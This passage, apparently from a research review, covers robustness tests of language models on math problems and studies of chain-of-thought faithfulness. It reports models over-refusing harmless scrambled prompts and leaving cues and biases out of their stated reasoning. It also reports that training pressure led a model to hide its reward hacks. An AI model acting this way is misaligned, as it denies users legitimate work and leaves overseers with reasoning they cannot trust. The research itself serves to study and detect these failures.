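No model's score dropped by more than 3.4 points on MAWPS and MultiArith, two simpler collections of word problems. The models may handle new numbers well when the text is short and direct. But GSM8K was also much harder to alter correctly. For example, if a problem mentions the same quantity twice, the procedure must change both mentions. Only 39% of the GSM8K problems passed the automatic checks, compared with 94% and 96% for the other two collections. No one hand-checked all the problems that passed, so some of the apparent errors on GSM8K may come from faults in the altered problems.

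### Repeating the irrelevant-clause test

The statistical objections do not apply to the NoOp results, where ICLR Blogposts found a significant drop for every model. The main objection to them is that some of the clauses may have been relevant.

Because Apple did not release the NoOp problems, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new set. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote clauses that were meant to be irrelevant and added them to 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then accepted only the 117 whose clauses it judged could not reasonably affect the answer, such as "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". It rejected a clause that changed the facts of a basketball problem by saying that a review had found three of a player's baskets were worth two points, not three.

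On the full set, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. On the 117 problems that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. The GPT-4o version was the one current at the time of the original study, so for this model at least, the smaller drop came from changing the test rather than from better training.

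A sample of 117 is large enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but not a drop of a few points. A more serious problem is that the filter may have removed some clauses because they were tempting rather than ambiguous. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", although many readers would see that last month's price does not apply today. Claude Opus 4.6 was a more lenient judge and passed 36% of the clauses, and the models showed no significant drop on that larger set either.

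Given these results, the 65% figure is not reliable evidence that models can't reason. The results do not show that models can ignore all distractions, and the longer irrelevant passages in Akimitsu's economics problems did lower accuracy.

### Scrambling the text of a problem

Another way to avoid harder arithmetic is to leave the whole problem intact and change only how it appears on the page. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. A short program can reverse each change exactly. There were four groups:

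- **Substituted words:** adding "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swapping words for their opposites, or wrapping them in meaningless symbols. The prompt defines any new meanings.
- **Mixed problems:** alternating the lines, words or letters of two problems, with an instruction to solve only the first.
- **Reversals:** reversing the order of the sentences, the order of the words, or the letters within each word.
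- **Grids:** writing the text in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth across rows or columns.

In the prompt, the researchers told the model which change they had made and asked it to recover the original problem before solving it, except for the "not not" change, which needs no explanation.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%, and two of them scored zero when the letters of two problems alternated. Scattering the letters forces a model to work with unfamiliar tokens, much as a typo does. The direction of the text also affected accuracy. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99% right when the text ran back and forth across rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns.

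These scores depend on both recovering the scrambled text and solving the problem. Asking models only to recover the text would show how much of the loss comes from each step. Models could also fail by reaching the length limit, because the researchers cut off answers at about 32,000 tokens and counted them as wrong. On the rectangle task, the small model Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and got nothing right.

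Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging letters or symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to smuggle in forbidden instructions. If a model refuses 50 of 100 problems and gets 48 of the others right, it scores 48% overall but 96% on the problems it answered. Neither number alone fairly measures its reasoning, since the refused problems may have been the hardest. Results should list refusals separately, because they make a model less useful but are not evidence of a mistake in its mathematics.

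### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues then removed the scrambling. They gave each model several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only its answer to the last. If the earlier problems had no influence, the model should do as well on the last problem as it does when given that problem alone.

All five open-weight models did worse on the last problem, including the largest, with 120 billion parameters. The commercial models declined less, but because of cost the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four problems. Answers here could be up to about 128,000 tokens long, and the researchers recorded how often models reached that limit.

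The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to the model being distracted by its earlier work. When a language model produces the next token, it combines information from all the earlier ones, giving each a weight called attention. In three of the open-weight models, the middle and later layers gave between 10% and 16.5% of their attention to the previous, irrelevant problems. This is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it, because the researchers did not test whether blocking this attention restored accuracy. Whatever the cause, putting many questions in one prompt to save money can change a test's results.

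### Measuring how much change a model can take

Most of these tests apply a change at a single strength, but *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used five levels. A language model generated 5,673 altered versions of the 100 original problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based, and 4,473 passed automatic checks, many of which relied on a language model's judgment. Six kinds of change kept the answer the same. These were paraphrases, typos, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. A seventh made the question unanswerable.

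Golsefid summarizes the results with two measures besides accuracy. Stability is a weighted accuracy in which larger changes count for more. Let *s*ᵢ be the model's score on test *i*, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *w*ᵢ be the share of the text that changed, based on matching sequences of characters. Then

$$\text{Stability}=\frac{\sum_i s_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose three tests change 10%, 30% and 60% of the text, and a model fails only the last. Its accuracy is 67%, but its Stability is (0.1 + 0.3)/(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6), or 40%. If it fails only the first test, its accuracy is the same but its Stability is 90%. Because the weight depends only on how much of the text changed, a long, harmless introduction can count for more than one confusing word, even if the word makes the problem harder.

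The Collapse Point is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. For a model that scores 90% on the original problems, this threshold is 72%. If it scores 88%, 80%, 71%, 74% and 60% at the five levels, its Collapse Point is level 3. If it scored 73% at every level, it would have no Collapse Point. With about 130 tests per level for each kind of change, a score can easily cross the threshold by chance.

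The four models are now old, but they show how the pattern of weaknesses can differ:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original problems | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Stability: paraphrases | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Stability: typos | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Stability: irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
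| Stability: conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled paraphrases, typos and irrelevant sentences about as well as the unaltered problems. GPT-4o-mini was easily distracted, while the smaller Phi-4-mini had most trouble with typos. All four models reached a Collapse Point with conflicting instructions, which ranged from mild suggestions to text posing as a command from an administrator. Whether obeying such a command is a reasoning error is debatable, as the model may simply have followed the latest instruction in its prompt.

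The four models also did poorly on problems with impossible premises, such as a shop selling more rolls than it has. Three of them identified the impossibility in only 7% to 8% of cases and usually calculated an answer in the rest. Phi-4-mini identified it in 47% of cases, although it was the weakest at ordinary problems. When a question lacked a necessary fact, all four models identified the omission in 92% to 95% of cases.

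The instruction to give a final number in a fixed format may have made models less likely to object, but this can't be the whole explanation, because they still objected to missing facts under the same format. A stronger reason for caution is that the language model GPT-4o-mini graded all the replies to unanswerable questions, including its own.

Golsefid's overall averages need careful interpretation for a related reason. o4-mini's accuracy over all kinds of change falls suddenly to 65% at level 5, but much of that fall comes from unanswerable questions with impossible premises. For unanswerable questions, the five levels represent different types of question rather than increasing severity, and impossible premises are level 5.

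### Changes made by experts

Automatic changes tend to be general, whereas a mathematician can look for where a particular problem is easy to misread. Štefánik and colleagues include these expert changes in their competition, along with paraphrases, typos and new settings for the same mathematics. The expert changes exploit conventions or assumptions that the problem leaves unstated, without changing the answer. On one olympiad problem, one such change cut GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy from 70% to 20%.

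The paper gives other examples from newer models. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one problem after a paraphrase, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another after typos. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 fell from 100% to 10% on a third problem when it was changed to have no solution.

Each figure describes one model on one problem. The researchers chose these cases to show that their changes can work, so the figures do not estimate how often such changes cause failures. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs each. If so, a fall from seven right answers to two has a p-value of about 0.07, without correcting for the selection of the most striking cases. The examples are most useful for suggesting what to test on a larger scale.

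Entrants in the competition have the harder task of predicting such failures from a model's internal calculations. The organizers' best starter method was right 69% of the time on a small sample, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Frontier models and weaker ones

The gap between frontier and weaker models depends on what the tester changes. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changed the story of a problem but kept its numbers and answer, for instance turning the spread of a plague into the spread of a rumor. Two people checked each new problem. The researchers also applied the method to GSM-Symbolic problems, whose names and numbers had already been changed. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy selected models lost compared with the original GSM8K problems, averaged over at least five runs.

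| Model | New names and numbers | New story | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 5.2 | 4.5 | 11.8 |
| Average of all 14 model settings | 2.4 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Reasoning models did only slightly better overall than the other models. The newer GPT-5.1 lost more than GPT-5 in every column.

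These drops are larger than ordinary changes of story would produce because of how Singh and colleagues selected the problems. They tried each new problem on three other models and discarded many that all three solved. This favored problems that are hard for models, and the original problems did not go through the same filter. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell by an average of about 28% relative to the original accuracy, compared with 3% to 14% at the setting used for the table.

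Some of the new wordings are also questionable. In one problem, a shopper takes $1,100 to a store, spends all but $11, and buys four items at 25 cents each and the rest at a dollar each, so she buys 1,088 of the dollar items. In the paper's example of a harder version, she spends $1,100 and gets 1% of her money back as change. Read literally, this means she spent $1,100, and the answer is 1,099.

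Three of the older findings no longer hold for the strongest models in these studies. Adding a single, truly irrelevant clause to grade-school problems does not make Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy collapse. New names and numbers in such problems lower most frontier models' accuracy by a few points at most, and harder arithmetic may explain some of that drop. Scrambled text, which makes many open-weight models fail, barely affects GPT-5.4 when the prompt explains how to unscramble it.

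Other weaknesses have lasted longer. The commercial models lost accuracy when the story changed, even if the filter exaggerates the loss, and GPT-5.4 still lost several points to typos in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The results for impossible premises come from older models and need repeating on current ones. Stronger models have replaced even GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so testers should measure each new model directly rather than assume it shares its predecessors' weaknesses or strengths.

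## Finding influences that a model's stated reasoning leaves out

Most of the tests with altered mathematics problems scored only final answers, not the working that models wrote first. That working doesn't always show where an answer came from. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B got an algebra problem wrong. When the researchers hinted at the correct option, the model wrote a coherent derivation of that option and never mentioned the hint. A reader could not have told this derivation from genuine reasoning.

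Testers can detect influences missing from a model's stated reasoning by planting a cue, a detail that should not decide the answer. They first check whether the cue changes the model's answer. If it does, they check whether the chain of thought includes the cue's influence.

### The basic test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applies the test to multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
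2. Pick one of the wrong options at random as the target. Ask again with a cue that points to it, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. Count the model as influenced if its answer changes and the new answer is the target.
4. For influenced answers only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

This gives two rates:

$$\text{influence rate}=\frac{\text{answers that changed to the target}}{\text{all runs with a cue}}$$

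$$\text{admission rate}=\frac{\text{answers that changed to the target and whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{answers that changed to the target}}$$

The admission rate leaves out answers that did not move to the target, because the model then had no such influence to acknowledge.

Some answers would have changed without any cue. Suppose a tester asks 500 four-option questions, and adding the cue moves 120 answers to the target and is followed by 20 changes to one of the two remaining options. If those 20 changes were random, and random changes are equally likely to land on any option, then about 10 of the 120 were also random. If the model acknowledges the cue in 60 of the 120 cases, its admission rate is 50%, but the rate among answers the cue changed is closer to 60 in 110, or 55%.

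Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in another, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was "A". They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations supported the wrong answers without mentioning the suggestion or the pattern.

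*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reused both cues. A suggested wrong answer lowered accuracy by 21.3 points when the model reasoned step by step, but by only 9.2 points when it split the question into parts and answered them separately. These figures measure how strongly the cue influenced the model, but they don't show that splitting the question made the model more likely to disclose the influence that remained.

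*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. It paired six kinds of cue with exam-style questions from the MMLU and GPQA collections. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

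### Why admission rates vary so much

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The table covers the five cues that consisted of added text. It gives two admission rates for the same responses because Young used two automatic methods to judge them.

| The prompt says that... | Influenced answers | Admission rate, strict judge | Admission rate, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
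| the model chose the target in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes in the target | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| a data tag lists the target as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects the target | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone found the target through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

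The strict judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other method searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor's belief, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. A response that notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds would pass the keyword search, although it doesn't say the opinion mattered. This probably explains most of the 43-point gap for the professor cue.

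DeepSeek-R1's admission rate was 74.8% under the strict judge, nearly twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the model may have changed. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from its admission rate unless the tester also reports the cues and the judge's instructions.

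The rate also depends on which text the judge reads. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

Finally, a high admission rate can hide many unacknowledged influences if the model follows cues often. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), who built a cue test called FACE-Eval, therefore calculate a third rate. If *F* is the share of all runs with a cue in which the answer follows it, and *V* is the share of those answers whose reasoning acknowledges this, the share of silent influence is

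$$S=F\,(1-V)$$

In Young's results, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the cue in 68.3% of influenced answers, compared with 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash. But cues changed 44.6% of Qwen's answers and only 22.4% of Seed's, so the share of all answers that a cue changed without being acknowledged was about 14% for both models.

Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with cues about the user's preferences, such as political leaning. The cue was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had apparently fetched, such as old emails. It either stated the preference or only implied it. All 15 models were less likely to acknowledge tailoring their answers when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the message, and less likely when the preference was implied than when it was stated. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not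 reliably eliminate the difference in acknowledgment between message and tool cues.

The absolute rates in that study are less certain than the comparisons. Each scenario was presented once with each of two opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took a side would match it half the time. The matching rate was between 43% and 58%. To limit coincidental matches, the researchers kept only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but some of the remaining matches may still have been coincidences, in which case the model had no influence to acknowledge.

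Models often don't disclose these influences even when asked about them afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' chains of thought, which reliably changed their answers, and then asked the models about the change. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence of the inserted reasoning 5.1% of the time when it was extreme and 35.3% of the time when it was plausible.

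### Searching for influences nobody planted

A cue test can only find influences that the tester has thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. They had language models make yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. For each task and model, their procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups with similar content and take three from each group.
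2. Show these 30 applications to a second language model and have it propose features that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or a formal writing style. It does not see the tested model's decisions.
3. Have a language model write instructions for adding and removing each feature, and use them to make two versions of an application. Discard features whose two versions also differ in other ways.
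4. Run the tested model on the original applications. Discard any feature that its reasoning cites in more than 30% of them.
5. Give the tested model both versions of 20 applications from each group, and find the pairs where its decisions differ. Discard the feature if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of these pairs.
6. Use McNemar's test to check whether the differing decisions favor one version more often than the other.
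7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with larger samples until the feature passes, fails or runs out of applications.

Because the second model receives none of the decisions in step 2, it can't pick out features that only happened to coincide with approvals. It also receives at most about 2% of the applications, while the later tests use between 766 and 2,500 per feature. The filter in step 3 removed 42% of the proposed features. Without this filter, adding a religious affiliation might also make an application longer or friendlier, and the tester could not tell which difference mattered.

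The reasoning "cites" a feature only if it treats that feature as relevant to the decision. Repeating that an applicant is Hindu does not count. A statement that religion is not a factor does count, because it shows a reader that the model considered religion. The language model GPT-5-mini makes these judgments. It agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample of 100, and it tended to mark citations where the annotators marked none.

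The 30% threshold allows for such mistakes. With a threshold of zero, a single false alarm from the judge could cause a real hidden influence to be discarded. The drawback is that an influence can pass even if up to 30% of the relevant responses mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference, because models usually cited a feature either very often or very rarely.

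### Testing many features in stages

A search like this can easily produce false findings. If 100 features have no effect and the tester accepts every p-value below 5%, about five of them will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of features tested. With *m* features and an overall limit *α*, each feature must reach *α*/*m*. The chance of any false finding is then at most the sum of the individual chances:

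$$P(\text{at least one false finding})\;\le\;m\times\frac{\alpha}{m}=\alpha$$

For 100 features and a 5% limit, each feature needs a p-value below 0.0005. The formula holds even if the features are related, such as two ways of indicating an applicant's gender. Arcuschin and colleagues count every feature that survives step 4, including those they discard later. Leaving out the discarded features would make the threshold too high.

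The limit applies to each combination of task and model. Three tasks and seven models made 21 searches, so if no feature had any effect, about one search could be expected to contain a false finding.

Checking the results after each stage creates the same problem again. A tester who looks five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 5%, will find a nonexistent effect about 14% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use a rule named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, which demands much stronger evidence at early stages. If *t* is the fraction of the applications used so far and *α*′ is the Bonferroni threshold, the p-value must be below

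$$\alpha_t=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *α*′/2. For a final threshold of 0.0005, a feature must have a p-value below about 0.0000009 to pass halfway through. After a quarter of the applications, the limit is about three in a trillion, so only a very strong effect can end the test that early.

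A second rule stops tests that are unlikely to succeed. Once 25 pairs have produced different decisions, the procedure simulates the remaining stages, assuming the effect stays the same size. If the feature reaches the threshold in fewer than 1% of the simulations, the procedure stops testing it. Together, the two rules reduce the number of model runs by about a third. They can also cause the procedure to miss small effects, so the lack of a finding does not show that a feature has no influence.

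### Hidden influences on hiring, loans and admissions

The seven models were Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced most of them. The influences that passed changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and by roughly 3 to 5 in the hiring task. An effect of 4 points means the model accepts 40 more out of 1,000 applications when the feature is present.

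All the gender effects favored women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favored minority applicants. In hiring, five of the seven models favored female candidates, and five favored candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The search also found influences that earlier studies of the hiring data had not looked for. QwQ-32B favored job candidates who knew Spanish, although the job description did not list it as a requirement. Both Gemma models favored loan applications written in a formal tone.

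The paper's main example is a loan application under the name Miguel Garcia, in two versions that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, saying his debts were too high for his income. It approved the other, saying his creditworthiness outweighed this concern. Neither response cited religion.

Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often (p = 0.0000009). It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The 3.7-point gap and its p-value imply that the decision differed in about 350 pairs, with roughly 220 favoring the minority religion and 130 favoring the majority one. The model answered each version only once, so many of these differences may be random. Random differences would split about evenly, so religion may have changed as few as 90 decisions,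 and there is no way to tell whether the Garcia application was one of them.

This also affects how to read the 30% threshold, because a model has no influence to cite when its decision changed by chance. Even if Claude had cited religion in all 90 cases that chance doesn't explain, the citation rate would have been only 26%, low enough to count as a hidden influence. The actual rate of 12.4% corresponds to about 43 pairs, so at least half of the 90 decisions came without any mention of religion. That still supports the finding of a hidden influence, but the citation rate suggests more omissions than the evidence establishes.

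Arcuschin and colleagues also report that about a third of the influences they found have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. This is odd for results that passed such a strict test. The most likely explanation is that the intervals were calculated as if the two versions of each application were unrelated, which makes the intervals too wide.

To test the whole procedure on known biases, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or disfavor 20 features, either secretly or openly. The procedure found 85% of the secret biases and correctly discarded all the open ones. The citation filter discarded the other six secret biases because ordinary financial reasoning contained related words.

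A model with few hidden influences can still be unfair, because it may state its biases openly. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden influences in the admissions task, mainly because its reasoning openly discussed 87% of the proposed features. One feature related to race came up in 67.5% of Grok's responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favor in its stated reasoning.

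Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of a feature on the decision, whether or not the effect is unfair. For instance, a model may favor clear writing without saying so, and a university may have good reasons to value clear writing. Someone who knows the task must therefore decide whether each effect the procedure flags is acceptable. The procedure also can't find a feature that the second model never proposes.

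### Whether reasoning must mention a cue to be faithful

Researchers usually call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and many treat an unmentioned cue as proof that it is unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute this. A model's internal calculation involves far more than a few sentences can describe, so in their view an omission may only mean the account is incomplete.

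The researchers first reproduced the usual result. Three small models answered questions with cues from a professor, a data tag, or black squares that marked the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80% of the influenced answers came with reasoning that did not mention the cue. The researchers then examined these responses in several ways.

The first test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the written reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of the silent responses in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and cue. A related test altered a model's weights to make it forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting one or more of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the responses where the test was possible.

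Next, they sampled 128 responses to each question. If *n* of the responses followed the cue and *c* of those mentioned it, the chance that *k* of the *n* responses include at least one mention is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor cue, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With the other cues, it hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence that many omissions reflect incomplete reporting.

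But this rate counts a question if any of its *k* responses mentions the cue, so it can never fall as *k* grows. A model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its responses to each question would reach about 90% with 16 tries. The experiment shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but a person who reads one response would usually find no mention.

The last experiment measured how much of the cue's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the suggested answer when the model receives prompt *x* and chain of thought *c*. Write *x*ₕ for the prompt with the cue and *c*ₕ for the reasoning it produced. The direct and indirect effects are

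$$\text{direct}=E\big[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\big]\qquad\text{indirect}=E\big[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\big]$$

Suppose the suggested answer has a probability of 10% without the cue. If adding the cue but keeping the reasoning written without it raises this to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If removing the cue but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present gives 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The researchers also found traces of the cue's words inside the models' layers.

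So the written reasoning often helped produce the answer rather than just justifying it afterwards, which is the strongest part of the objection. But this doesn't help a reader who wants to know what influenced the model. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument, and that argument determines the answer, the reader sees only the argument, not the opinion's influence on it.

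Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties that people in the dispute tend to mix up. Reasoning is sufficient if it contains enough information to determine the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds nothing more about the answer once the reasoning is known. It is necessary if changing the reasoning would change the answer. The three-dots test measures necessity, while a cue test looks for influences missing from the text. Tests of the three properties can't replace a cue test, because reasoning with all three could still fail to mention the professor if his opinion affected the answer only by shaping the argument.

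The alternative tests also have problems. Angdembay and colleagues compared several of them with human judgments of whether models' reasoning was faithful. One popular measure removes each reasoning step in turn and records how much the probability of the answer changes. It ranked a faithful response above an unfaithful one only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A likely reason is that a model that has solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while an argument built around a predetermined answer no longer supports that answer when a step is removed.

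Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRoS* that removing a reasoning step also removes information, so a changed answer may reflect that loss and be weak evidence that the model had relied on the step. They instead shuffle the steps, keeping the content of each one. When they rewarded a small model during training for reasoning whose order mattered, it acknowledged cues in 34.0% of the answers those cues had influenced, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative training method.

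Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the responses it marked as mentioning the cue did, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Some of the responses it marked as not mentioning the cue may therefore have mentioned it. The researchers repeated the first two tests using only responses that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

Some critics accept that a cue test usefully measures whether a model reports a known influence, but they object to calling every omission unfaithful. A tester can address this objection by reporting that a cue changed the answer and that the reasoning did not mention it, without claiming that the reasoning did not contribute to the answer.

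### How training can make a model silent

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a small training run to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's chain of thought. The run shows how much the meaning of an omission from the chain of thought can change within a single model. The results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, concern reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

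Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its output. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less often, although Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

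If the model produced 1,000 hacks at the start and 1,260 at the end, the number it mentioned would fall from 888 to about 801, and the number it left out would rise from 112 to about 459. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would conclude that hacking had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by 26%.

The same figures show how much a single silent response can reassure a tester. Let *π* be the share of tasks in which the model takes a shortcut, and *s* the share of shortcuts that it leaves unmentioned. If it never mentions a shortcut that it did not take, then

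$$P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{no mention})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+1-\pi}$$

If a model takes shortcuts in 20% of tasks, a response that mentions no shortcut has a 2.7% chance of containing one when *s* is 11.2%, and an 8.3% chance when *s* is 36.4%. A tester who measured *s* before the training run and still used that value afterwards would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

Models can also leave influences out of their stated reasoning without direct pressure on that reasoning. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models in settings where following a cue earned a reward, the models learned to exploit the cues but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If *s*, the chance that a model using a shortcut doesn't mention it, is 98%, finding no mention would lower the estimated chance of a shortcut only from 20% to 19.7%.

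## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

Most of the tests described so far use altered inputs that the tester prepares in advance, so the error rate measures how well the model handles that kind of change. In a search, the tester uses the model's responses to decide what to try next. Jia and Liang did this on a small scale by trying several distracting sentences on each model and keeping the most damaging one.

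A search can find failures that a fixed test would almost never include. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied programs that keep a simulated human body standing. The typical program fell about once in 110,000 attempts. With random starting positions, a tester would need more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the program's training had taken. The researchers trained a second network to predict which starting positions cause falls, using records from earlier in the program's training, when it fell more often. When they used these predictions to choose starting positions, they needed about 33 attempts to find a fall.

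The method works only if the finished program still fails in ways that resemble its early failures. The researchers also tried simply replaying the positions that had caused falls during training. For one of the five programs, this found no falls, although the program still fell from other positions.

A search shows that a failure exists, but estimating how often it happens takes extra work. For example, one fall in 33 chosen attempts does not mean that the program falls 3% of the time.

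### Rearranging the objects in a picture

Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, turned the search into a game between two networks. They used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. A typical question asks for the size of the cube to the left of a brown object, which is itself behind a red ball. One network answers the questions. The other, called the adversary, learns to move the objects so that the correct answer stays the same but the first network's answer changes. Each round has four steps:

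1. The adversary receives a scene and a question, and chooses one of 49 possible moves for each object.
2. A short program that comes with the question works out the correct answer for the new scene. If the answer has changed, the scene is invalid.
3. A second check enforces the dataset's own rules. Objects must stay within the usual area, keep a minimum distance from each other and remain visible.
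4. If the scene passes both checks, graphics software draws it, the tested model answers the question again, and the adversary receives a reward.

| Outcome | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|
| A correct answer becomes wrong | 1 |
| A wrong answer changes | 0.1 |
| The answer stays the same | −0.1 |
| The new scene is invalid | −0.8 |

The check in step 3 was necessary because without it the adversary learned to spread the objects so far apart that the whole scene looked zoomed out. The models then mistook large objects for small ones, but these errors showed little except that the models had not been trained on such images.

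The adversary needs only the tested model's answers, so this is a black-box test. The researchers trained a separate adversary for each batch of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions and ran thirty trials. The table shows the average accuracy of the seven models after the adversary moved the objects, and the worst result for a batch of ten.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Batches of 10 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 1,000 | Worst batch of 10, before → after |
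|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1% | 61.8% | 66.1% | 70.2% | 80% → 28% |
| RN | 93.2% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 90.5% | 100% → 47% |
| FiLM | 96.2% | 83.9% | 89.1% | 93.8% | 100% → 48% |
| State-input transformer | 96.8% | 89.3% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 100% → 77% |
| IEP | 96.9% | 84.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 100% → 48% |
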